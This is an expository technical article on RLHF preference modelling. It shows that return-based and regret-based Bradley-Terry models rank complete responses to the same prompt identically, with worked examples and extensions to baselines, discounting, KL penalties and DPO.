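# Return versus regret when comparing language-model responses to the same prompt

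## Return, regret and the comparison of responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People look at two examples of a system's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm uses many such choices to work out a reward function, which scores behaviour, and a second stage of training then pushes the system towards behaviour that scores highly. For large language models, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one.

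To infer rewards from choices, an algorithm's designer has to assume something about what people judge when they choose. People may judge the reward that a behaviour collected, its *return*, or how far it fell short of the best possible behaviour, its *regret*. In chess, where the reward comes only at the end of the game, a player who has just blundered a queen has the same return so far as an opponent who has played well, but the blunder already carries a large regret. Researchers use both assumptions, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) lists them as the two mainstream models of preference.

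### From choices to a reward function

A stretch of behaviour shown to an annotator goes by the name of a segment, written $\sigma$. Suppose that each segment has a score $f(\sigma)$, which the annotator feels but nobody else can see. A preference model is a formula that turns two scores into the probability that the person prefers one segment to the other. The usual formula is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{f(\sigma_1)}}{e^{f(\sigma_1)} + e^{f(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2)]}}.$$

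Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{f(\sigma_1)}$ gives the second, which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 4 gives about 98%. This formula is called the Bradley-Terry model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. As with Elo points, only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both scores changes no probability.

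Fitting a reward function means running this formula backwards. The algorithm starts with a candidate $\hat r$, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters, and uses it to compute the scores. For each pair in the dataset it then looks up the probability that the formula gives to the choice the annotator really made. The cross-entropy loss adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

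$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid \hat r).$$

A pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if the formula gave the recorded choice a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss, which is equivalent to making the recorded choices as likely as possible. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote each way. They also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however large the gap between the clips.

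The method for training reward models for language models is now quite uniform. As *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, a transformer network reads the prompt and a response and outputs a number at every token (a word or piece of a word). Only the number at the last token enters the loss, and the rest go unused.

The loss has the same form whether $f$ is the return of a segment or its negated regret, so the same code runs for either. Distinguishing the two requires describing behaviour as a series of decisions.

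### Text generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action; the task then pays a reward and moves to a next state. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out how text generation fits this mould. The state at step $t$ is the prompt $x$ together with all the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token:

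$$s_t = (x, y_0, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t.$$

The first state is the prompt alone. Each action adds one token to the text. The task ends when the model picks an end-of-text token, and no reward can follow. In practice developers also cap the length of a response, so *Hista and Numca* (2026) also treats a text that reaches the cap as finished.

Transitions in this process are deterministic, even though language models usually pick their tokens at random. The randomness is in the choice of action. A model might continue a sentence with "cat" 30% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time, but once it has picked "cat", the next state is always the old text plus "cat". In a board game with dice, by contrast, the resulting position still depends on how the dice fall after the player decides to roll.

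Rewards need a little more care. Annotators judge whole responses, so what they have in mind is a single score $R(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and complete response $y$, and not a price for each token. Han and Hu turn this score into token rewards by paying all of it at the end:

$$r(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} R(x, y) & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the end-of-text token,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

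A reward in a Markov decision process may depend only on the current state and action, but it can still reflect the quality of a whole essay if the state contains the prompt and every earlier token. When the model picks the end-of-text token, a judgement about the whole response (that its last paragraph contradicts its first, say) is then a judgement about that one state. This would not work if the state contained only the latest few words.

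Giving the reward only at the end of a response is a convention. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) writes the preference model with a sum of rewards over all tokens, which includes the single final reward as a special case. Training software also commonly subtracts a small penalty at each token for drifting away from a reference model (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026). These penalties apply later, when the language model learns from the finished reward function, so annotators comparing two responses never see them.

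*CPGD* (2025) gives both the token-level description and a coarser one, in which the whole response is a single action and the task ends after one step. The total reward is the same in both, but only the token-level description records where in the response the model went wrong. Regret is a sum over those places.

### Partial return, value, advantage and regret

Take a segment that starts in state $s_0$, contains the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ and ends in state $s_n$. Its partial return is the sum of the rewards along the way:

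$$\Sigma_\sigma r = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t).$$

The return is called "partial" because a segment may cover only part of the task. For a complete response with the reward on the last token, the partial return is $R(x, y)$. The sum leaves later rewards undiscounted, as is usual for text.

Regret needs a notion of what was possible. The value $V^*(s)$ is the expected sum of future rewards from state $s$ onwards if every later decision is the best one available. At the prompt, this is the score of the best response that anyone could write to it. Once the task is over there is nothing left to earn, and $V^*$ is zero. A companion quantity, $Q^*(s, a)$, is the expected sum when the next action is $a$ and all decisions after it are the best available. The difference between the two is the advantage:

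$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s).$$

The name "advantage" is unfortunate because $A^*$ is never positive. No action can beat the best action, so $A^*$ is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Suppose the best possible response to a prompt would score 10, but the model opens with a token after which the best possible score is 7. That token has an advantage of $-3$. Any token that still allows a score of 10 has an advantage of zero.

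Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define the regret of a segment as the negated sum of these advantages:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

A segment made up of best actions has a regret of zero, and any mistake makes the figure positive. Putting each measure into the logistic formula gives the two preference models:

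$$P_{\text{return}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r\right),$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\right).$$

The order flips in the second line because less regret is better.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between return and regret with a small grid world, where an agent moves between cells to reach a goal and loses one point per step. They show two segments of two steps each. In the left segment, both steps take the agent away from the goal, and in the right segment, both follow a shortest route towards it. Each segment therefore has a partial return of $-2$. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper from the same group, reports a regret of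 4 for the left segment and 0 for the right.

The arithmetic is short. An agent that stands $d$ steps from the goal can do no better than walk straight there, so $V^* = -d$. A step towards the goal costs one point and leaves the agent $d - 1$ steps away:

$$A^* = -1 - (d - 1) + d = 0.$$

A step away from the goal also costs one point, but it leaves the agent $d + 1$ steps away:

$$A^* = -1 - (d + 1) + d = -2.$$

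The agent has wasted that step and will need another to undo it, so two such steps make a regret of 4. The formula predicts that people will split evenly between the two segments if the score is partial return, but that about 98% will choose the right-hand one if the score is regret. The predictions differ because the left-hand segment ends with the agent further from the goal than when it began, which regret counts and partial return does not.

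### Where the two models came from

Christiano and colleagues introduced the partial return model to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. They wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without a hand-written reward, so they asked contractors to compare video clips of one to two seconds. In some domains, people found comparing clips easier than giving a numerical score. To infer the hidden reward from these choices, the researchers made the simple assumption that the chance of preferring a clip grows exponentially with the reward summed over its length. The two clips in a pair generally began in different states, because the researchers did not want their method to rely on resetting the task to a chosen state. They noted that this complicates the interpretation of the comparisons, but found that their algorithm still worked. Later work on language models adopted the assumption,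 largely without discussing it.

Knox and colleagues challenged the use of partial return to model preferences in 2022, on two grounds. First, partial return leaves out how good the situation is at the start and end of a segment. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has lost no reward yet, while another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The scrape reduces reward, so the first car has the higher partial return, though few people would prefer its driving. Second, partial return gives credit for luck. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision on average, but a segment in which the ticket wins has a high return. Regret accounts for both points because it compares each action with the best alternative and averages over possible outcomes. But it requires more of the annotator, who must know an action's advantage or be able to estimate it, as *SP3O* (2026)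 points out.

The question is still open for language models. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, propose training on regret instead of reward because, they argue, people judge a piece of reasoning by imagining where it will lead. They define regret slightly differently, subtracting from $V^*$ the return expected if the model that wrote the text continues it, rather than the return from the best continuation. That model's likely later mistakes therefore also add to a step's regret.

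"Regret" also has older meanings that are easily confused with this one. One comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm must repeatedly choose between slot machines whose payouts it does not know. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives the usual definition of expected total regret in this problem, which is the amount lost by not playing the best machine at each step. Bandit regret and the regret of a segment both add up shortfalls, but bandit regret covers the whole period in which an algorithm learns, and researchers use it to evaluate that learning. The regret of a segment measures the shortfall in one finished piece of behaviour, and it applies even to a model that has stopped learning.

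Regret is also an emotion, which psychologists describe as "a comparison-based emotion of self-blame". *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* traces this definition back to economic theories of choice. An annotator who follows the regret model need not feel this emotion, and is judging somebody else's decisions. *Once bitten, twice shy* does make a similar distinction, though, separating regret, where a different choice would have turned out better, from disappointment, where the same choice could have turned out better. The technical quantity likewise counts bad choices and excludes bad luck.

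### The question for a given dataset

The regret and partial return models disagree about the grid, the car and the lottery ticket because the segments stop halfway or start from different situations, or because chance decides what happens after the action. Two complete responses to the same prompt have none of these features, and Knox and colleagues note briefly in the 2022 paper that the regret model then reduces to the partial return model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) likewise observe that most applications to language models involve single-step decisions, which removes the difference between the two models.

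Some datasets, however, contain answers cut off at a length limit or single steps of a longer argument. Others compare responses to different prompts, turns from the middle of a conversation, or runs in which the model called a search engine, whose results can change from day to day. Before fitting a model to such a dataset, anyone who has one or is about to pay for one therefore needs to know whether the choice between return and regret would change which response in each pair comes out ahead, or the probability that people prefer it.

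## Proving that the two rankings agree

Regret depends on a segment's reward, the values of its start and end states, and luck. Partial return depends only on the reward. The two measures can therefore rank a pair of segments differently only if the segments differ in start value, end value or luck. This can be proved for any Markov decision process in a few lines of algebra. For two complete responses to the same prompt, the start values, end values and luck are each equal or zero.

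### The regret of a single segment

Take one step of a segment. In state $s_t$ the system takes action $a_t$, collects the reward $r_t$ and moves to $s_{t+1}$. Before the outcome is settled, the action is worth $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$, which averages over everything that could happen next. Afterwards it has turned out to be worth $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. The gap between the two is the luck in that step:

$$\ell_t = \left[ r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) \right] - Q^*(s_t, a_t).$$

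Solving for $Q^*$ and putting the result into the definition of the advantage gives

$$A^*(s_t, a_t) = Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) - \ell_t.$$

The negated regret of the segment is the sum of these advantages. When they are added up, nearly all the values cancel, because each state in the middle of the segment appears once with a plus sign (as the end of one step) and once with a minus sign (as the start of the next). With three steps, for example,

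$$[V^*(s_1) - V^*(s_0)] + [V^*(s_2) - V^*(s_1)] + [V^*(s_3) - V^*(s_2)] = V^*(s_3) - V^*(s_0).$$

Only the two outer values survive, however long the segment is. Writing $L(\sigma)$ for the sum of the luck over all steps, the result is

$$-\text{regret}(\sigma) = \underbrace{\Sigma_\sigma r}_{\text{partial return}} + \underbrace{V^*(s_n)}_{\text{end value}} - \underbrace{V^*(s_0)}_{\text{start value}} - \underbrace{L(\sigma)}_{\text{luck}}.$$

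We can check the formula in the grid world. Suppose the agent that walks away from the goal starts 5 steps from it and ends 7 steps from it. Its partial return is $-2$, its end value is $-7$, its start value is $-5$, and no step involves chance. The formula gives $-2 - 7 + 5 = -4$, which matches the regret of 4 found by adding up the advantages.

An example from Knox and colleagues shows the luck term at work. An agent can play safe and receive 0, or take a gamble that pays 11 half the time and costs 10 the other half. The task then ends. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice and $V^*$ at the start is 0.5. If the agent gambles and loses, its partial return is $-10$ and its luck is $-10 - 0.5 = -10.5$. The formula gives

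$$-10 + 0 - 0.5 + 10.5 = 0.$$

The gamble is the best action, so its regret is zero whether the agent wins or loses. If the agent wins, the luck is $+10.5$. Playing safe has a regret of 0.5. An annotator who follows regret therefore prefers the gamble even when it loses, while one who follows partial return ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last. Lowering the prize from 11 to 9 would make the gamble worse than playing safe and reverse the regret ranking, but it wouldn't change the ranking by partial return.

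Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the sum of the three terms other than luck as a separate preference model, which they call the change in expected return. On this measure the lost gamble scores $-10.5$, although the decision was right. The model describes someone who judges by what actually happened but also cares how good the situation was before and after.

### Comparing two segments

Both preference models depend only on the difference between two scores. Applying the formula to each segment and subtracting gives

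$$\begin{aligned}
\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1) = {} & \left[ \Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r \right] \\
& + \left[ V^*(\text{end}_1) - V^*(\text{end}_2) \right] \\
& - \left[ V^*(\text{start}_1) - V^*(\text{start}_2) \right] \\
& - \left[ L(\sigma_1) - L(\sigma_2) \right].
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the difference in partial return. The two models agree whenever the other three lines add up to zero, and each of those lines is zero under a simple condition.

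Two responses to the same prompt begin in the same state, so their start values are equal and cancel.

No reward can follow the end-of-text token, so both complete responses have an end value of zero, even though their final texts differ.

**Deterministic transitions.** When each action can lead to only one next state, as in text generation, $Q^*$ averages over a single outcome. It therefore equals what the action turned out to be worth, so the luck in every step is zero.

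With all three conditions in place, the regret of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is simply

$$\text{regret}(x, y) = V^*(x) - R(x, y).$$

Regret is the return of the best possible response, $V^*(x)$, minus the return of this one. $V^*(x)$ is a prompt constant, meaning that it depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to the regret of every response to that prompt and changes no comparison between them. Ranking responses from lowest to highest regret therefore gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest return, whether there are two responses or ten.

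The agreement between the two rankings for responses to the same prompt is the special case that Knox and colleagues noted in 2022. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved it for text. The proof runs in the opposite direction, from a response's total reward to its advantages. It adds and subtracts the value of the next state at every token, then regroups the terms. The total reward then equals the value of the prompt, plus the sum of the advantages, minus the value of the finished text, which is zero. The value of the prompt is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the preference model. Rafailov and colleagues use the same cancellation in a version that includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

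The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the models to agree. For instance, two unfinished texts might have the same end value, or two unequal differences might offset each other. The values are hidden, so nobody can count on this in a dataset.

### A worked example

Consider a prompt $x$ with only four possible responses. The model first writes token A or token B, and then writes 1 or 2, which stands for the rest of the response, including the end-of-text token. An annotator's hidden scores for the complete responses are:

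- A1: 5
- A2: 1
- B1: 4
- B2: 3

The best response is A1, so $V^*(x) = 5$. After A, a score of 5 is still possible, so choosing A has an advantage of zero. After B, the best possible score is 4, so choosing B has an advantage of $-1$. For the second choice, writing 2 after A lowers the best possible score from 5 to 1, an advantage of $-4$, and writing 2 after B lowers it from 4 to 3, an advantage of $-1$.

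| Response | Score | Advantage of first choice | Advantage of second choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| B1 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

In every row, the score and the regret add up to 5.

Now compare B1 with A2. B1 opens with the worse token and then makes the best of it. A2 opens with the better token and then throws the opportunity away. It might seem that regret, which looks at decisions, would give A2 some credit for its good start. It gives none, because the later mistake costs everything that the good start made possible. B1 leads by $4 - 1 = 3$ points on return and by $4 - 1 = 3$ points on regret. Both preference models therefore predict that an annotator chooses B1 with probability

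$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-3}} \approx 0.953.$$

The other five pairs also match. For example, A1 leads A2 by 4 and B1 leads B2 by 1 on both measures. The match depends on the responses being complete, because the unfinished texts A and B both have a return of zero but have regrets of 0 and 1.

The two responses can be of any length, although both have two steps in the example. The values in the middle cancel however many there are, and the end value is always zero. Zeng and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both allow the two responses to differ in length. If annotators like or dislike long answers, that taste is part of the score $R(x, y)$, so it affects both models equally.

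### Any baseline will do

So far the advantages have compared each token with the best one available. Reinforcement learning more often compares an action with the average behaviour of a policy. A policy is a rule, such as a language model, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of future rewards when policy $\pi$ makes every choice from state $s$ onward. The advantage $A^\pi(s, a)$ is how much higher or lower that expected sum is if the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ makes the later choices. Zeng and colleagues prove their result for the advantage of any policy.

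Take a policy that chooses between the two options at random with equal probability, both at the first token and at the second. After A it can expect an average of 5 and 1, which is 3. After B it can expect an average of 4 and 3, which is 3.5. At the prompt its value is therefore 3.25. The sums of its advantages are:

- A1: $-0.25 + 2 = 1.75$
- A2: $-0.25 - 2 = -2.25$
- B1: $+0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75$
- B2: $+0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$

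B1 still leads A2 by 3. Each sum exceeds the negated regret in the table by 1.75, the difference between the prompt's two values, 5 and 3.25.

The ranking of the tokens does depend on the policy, though. B is a worse opening than A if the writer then makes the best choice, but a better one if the writer chooses at random, because A could then lead to a score of 1. Changing the baseline redistributes credit and blame among a response's tokens but doesn't change which complete response ranks higher.

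Pan and Schölkopf (2024) describe the same relation in *Skill or Luck?* as a way to split up a return. In a deterministic task, the return is the average return from the starting state plus the contributions of the individual actions, which for B1 gives $3.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 4$. They also point out that this holds for any sequence of actions, whoever produced it. The proof therefore applies to each pair even if a dataset mixes responses from several models and from people.

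The cancellation works even with numbers that are not the values of any policy. Suppose an annotator wrongly believes that a text beginning with A is worth 100. The annotator will rate the first token of A2 far too high and the second too low by the same amount, so the two errors cancel. A wrong belief about the best possible response to the prompt also cancels, provided that the annotator holds it while judging both responses. Annotators therefore need to know less to follow the regret model when they compare complete responses than they do elsewhere. They don't have to know any values correctly, as long as they judge the finished text correctly.

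For the proof to work, both values in each subtraction have to come from the same policy. Kim and colleagues' variant of regret mixes two policies, subtracting the return expected under the model that wrote the text from the best possible value. Summed over tokens for the random policy above, this shortfall would be $(5 - 3) + (5 - 5) = 2$ for A1 and $(5 - 3.5) + (4 - 4) = 1.5$ for B1. B1 would rank ahead of A1 because its total is smaller, despite its lower score. The equivalence therefore holds for regret as Knox and colleagues define it, and for its counterpart under any single policy, but not automatically for every quantity called regret.

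### Why random sampling does not matter

Sampling makes the choice of each token random, but the chosen token fully determines the next state. Pan and Schölkopf formalize this distinction by treating the environment as a second player, called nature, which picks the next state after the agent acts. Nature's advantage is the value of the state it picked minus the average value of the states it could have picked. They call the sum of the agent's advantages "skill" and the sum of nature's advantages "luck". In text generation, nature can only add the chosen token to the text, so its advantage is always zero.

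A bad token therefore counts as a mistake even if a random number generator picked it. Suppose a model writes A and then has a 95% chance of continuing with 1, but draws 2. In the regret calculation, writing 2 has an advantage of $-4$, the same as if the model always wrote 2 after A. Sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, affect which responses end up in the dataset but not how either measure scores them.

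Inconsistent annotators do not add luck either. The same person may choose B1 on Monday and A2 on Tuesday, but this randomness comes after both responses are finished, and both models account for it in the same way, through the logistic function.

In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues warn against confusing two kinds of sequence: the tokens of a single response, which a model writes without contact with the outside world, and the turns of a conversation, where a person replies between responses and nobody can be sure what that person will write. The proof covers the tokens of a single response. It gives the same result if the whole response counts as a single action, because the only advantage to add up is then $R(x, y) - V^*(x)$.

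### From equal rankings to equal probabilities

The conditions guarantee that return and regret rank responses in the same order. For the probabilities to match as well, the formula that turns scores into choices must depend only on the difference between two scores.

The logistic function has this property, and so do several common variations. If an annotator has a 10% chance of answering at random, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the probability of choosing B1 over A2 falls from 0.953 to $0.9 \times 0.953 + 0.05 \approx 0.907$ under both models. An annotator who always picks the better response also behaves identically under both models.

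The prompt constant does not cancel in a rule based on ratios, so scores and regrets can give different choice probabilities even when they rank the responses in the same order. If people choose each response in proportion to its score, they choose A1 over A2 with probability $5/(5 + 1)$, or about 83%. If they instead choose each response in proportion to the *other* response's regret, they choose A1 with probability $4/(4 + 0)$, or 100%.

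The two models must also use the same scale. A preference model can multiply the difference in scores by a constant before applying the logistic function, and a smaller constant describes noisier choices. If the constant were 1 in the return model and 0.5 in the regret model, the return model would give B1 a 95% probability of being preferred to A2, while the regret model would give it 82%. Knox and colleagues leave this constant out because changing it has the same effect as multiplying every reward by the same number. In ordinary reward learning the constant matters little, because the algorithm can make up for a smaller one by learning larger rewards. It can matter when the loss contains other terms, such as a penalty on large rewards, because scaling the rewards changes that penalty.

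Comparisons of complete responses to the same prompt also can't be used to determine whether annotators follow the return model or the regret model. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues describe a more general model that gives separate weights to start value, partial return and end value. The return model puts weight only on partial return, while the regret model for deterministic tasks gives equal weight to all three, with a minus sign for the start value. In these comparisons, the start values cancel and the end values are zero, so their weights don't affect any prediction, and no number of such comparisons is enough to estimate them. Telling return from regret requires comparisons that break at least one of the three conditions.

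### Discounting

Some tasks value a reward less the later it comes. The usual way to express this is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its face value. The advantage in a deterministic task then becomes

$$A^*(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The equivalence survives if the sum of advantages uses the same weights as the sum of rewards. This is how Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, write the regret model. The values in the middle cancel as before, because the value of each state appears once with weight $\gamma^{t} \times \gamma$ and once with weight $-\gamma^{t+1}$:

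$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t A^*(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^n V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0).$$

For complete responses to the same prompt, the last two terms again drop out of the comparison. Knox and colleagues restate their special case in this form.

The equivalence fails if someone computes the advantages with a discount factor but then adds them up without weights. Each value in the middle of the response now leaves a small remainder:

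$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + \gamma V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0) - (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} V^*(s_t).$$

The final sum depends on a response's route and its number of tokens. The effect is small in the four-response example with $\gamma = 0.9$, where B1 leads A2 by 3.1 on the unweighted sum of advantages and by 3 on the plain sum of rewards.

In longer responses it can outweigh everything else. Suppose an annotator gives a score of 10 to two responses to the same prompt, one with 11 tokens and the other with 101. Suppose also that stopping at any earlier point would have earned 10. If $\gamma = 0.99$, every token except the last has an advantage of $0.99 \times 10 - 10 = -0.1$. The unweighted sums are $-1$ for the short response and $-10$ for the long one. A preference model using these sums would predict that people choose the short response more than 99.9% of the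 time, even though both have the same score.

With matching weights, return and regret would both rank the short response above the long one. The discounted score is $0.99^{10} \times 10 \approx 9.0$ for the short response and $0.99^{100} \times 10 \approx 3.7$ for the long one. A discount factor below 1 therefore penalizes length in both models when the reward comes at the end.

There is little reason to use a discount factor below 1 here. An annotator reads the complete response before judging it, and Knox and colleagues note that psychologists and economists have firmly established that people do not typically discount by a constant factor per step. Hejna and colleagues list the need to know the annotator's discount factor as a limitation of their method. Setting $\gamma$ to 1, as Zeng and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

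### Checking a pair of responses

The proof covers one pair of responses at a time, so it can apply to some pairs in a dataset and not to others. Three checks are enough to determine whether it applies to a given pair.

1. **Did both responses start from the same text?** Compare everything that the model had in front of it, including any hidden instructions, earlier turns and attached documents, and not only the user's last message. If anything differs, the start values may differ too.
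2. **Did both responses finish?** Look for the end-of-text token in each, and make sure that annotators saw the response through to that point. If either response stops early and more could have followed, its end value may not be zero.
3. **Did the model write everything after the prompt?** Look for search results, program output, replies from a user or any other text that came from outside and could have turned out differently. If there is any, the luck term may not be zero. Random sampling of the model's own tokens does not count. Nor does a tool that was available but that neither response used.

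If a pair passes all three checks, return and regret rank the same response higher. They also give the same preference probability under the logistic model if both use the same scale and either no discounting or the same discount weights. Whoever fits the reward function can then use the simpler return model for that pair. If a pair fails a check, the difference which that check tests for remains in the comparison, and its size determines whether the choice of model matters.

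## What a model trained on such comparisons has learned

Suppose every pair in a dataset passes the three checks. One designer believes the annotators judged return, another believes they judged regret, and each trains a network that outputs one number per response. For any candidate reward function, both preference models give each recorded choice the same probability, because $V^*(x)$ cancels within each pair. The whole dataset therefore has the same likelihood and loss under both models. If the designers start from the same weights and use the pairs in the same order, they finish with identical networks and disagree only about what to call the output.

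More data does not help distinguish the return model from the regret model. Suppose 1,000 people compare B1 with A2 from the four-response example, where B1 leads by 3 points, and 953 of them choose B1. The loss is about 190 under both models. If only 700 choose B1, the loss rises to about 949 under both, and both designers conclude that the lead is nearer 0.85 than 3. A large dataset can provide evidence that the scores are wrong, or that the logistic formula describes people's choices poorly, but that evidence counts equally against both models. The models also have equal losses on pairs held back from training. Somebody who thought the regret model 70% likely before seeing the data should still think it 70% likely afterwards.

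### The prompt constant

The annotators' choices determine only the gaps between responses to the same prompt. Even with unlimited data, the learned score therefore has the form

$$f(x, y) = R(x, y) + c(x),$$

where the prompt constant $c(x)$ can be any number. Setting it to zero makes the score a return, and setting it to $-V^*(x)$ makes the score a negated regret, or sum of advantages. Reading the output as reward or as advantage is therefore a choice of constant, and a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 such constants open.

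In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy when a language model is trained on them with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) extends both proofs to training that rewards randomness and uses no reference model.

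A real network still has to output some number, and its starting weights, any penalty on large outputs and the way it generalizes between prompts all influence the constant. Some developers set the constant on purpose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues mention earlier projects that shifted the rewards so that they averaged zero on each prompt. This turns the score into something close to an advantage, with the policy that wrote the responses as the baseline.

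Comparisons between responses to the same prompt always leave at least one constant per prompt undetermined. They can leave more. If annotators compare response A1 with A2 and B1 with B2, all for the same prompt, but never compare an A response with a B response, the gap between the two pairs is also undetermined. The network's estimate of that gap then depends on what it learned from other prompts.

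### Adding a penalty for drift

The same cancellation occurs when the language model pays a penalty for drifting from its reference model. For a prompt $x$, training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has a known solution:

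$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x, y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(x, y) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

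The last term depends only on the prompt. Substituting this log-ratio into the objective gives $R(x, y) - (R(x, y) - \beta \log Z(x)) = \beta \log Z(x)$ for every response, which is the highest value any policy can achieve from this prompt after the penalty is subtracted. If we call this value $V^*(x)$, the right-hand side becomes $R(x, y) - V^*(x)$. This is the formula for the negated regret of a complete response, except that $V^*(x)$ now includes the best policy's penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

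In the four-response example, take a reference model that writes each response 25% of the time, and let $\beta = 1$. Then

$$Z(x) = \frac{e^5 + e^1 + e^4 + e^3}{4} \approx 56.5, \qquad \log Z(x) \approx 4.03.$$

The best policy writes A1 about 66% of the time, A2 1%, B1 24% and B2 9%. The log-ratios are about 0.97, −3.03, −0.03 and −1.03.

A1 has a positive score, which is impossible for a negated regret without the penalty, because the penalty lowers the baseline. The best policy still writes the weaker responses sometimes, so its average reward is 4.53. Subtracting its drift penalty of 0.50 leaves a baseline of 4.03, which is below A1's reward of 5. Changing $\beta$ moves the baseline between the two that have already appeared. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is weaker and the baseline rises to 4.86, close to the best response's reward of 5. With $\beta = 10$ the penalty is stronger and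 the baseline falls to 3.36, close to the average reward of 3.25 for a policy that chooses at random.

| What the score measures | Constant subtracted | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Negated regret | 5 | 0 | −4 | −1 | −2 |
| Advantage over a random policy | 3.25 | 1.75 | −2.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Log-ratio with a KL penalty | 4.03 | 0.97 | −3.03 | −0.03 | −1.03 |
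| Log-probability with an entropy bonus | 5.42 | −0.42 | −4.42 | −1.42 | −2.42 |

The gap between any two responses is the same in every row. For example, B1 always leads A2 by 3. The last row comes from the basic form of contrastive preference learning, Hejna and colleagues' method, which uses a bonus for randomness (entropy) and no reference model. In this method, the advantage is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives a token or response. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so these advantages are never positive.

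### Two derivations of the same loss

Using the log-ratios as scores in the logistic formula gives a loss that contains only the language model and its reference:

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \text{logistic}\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

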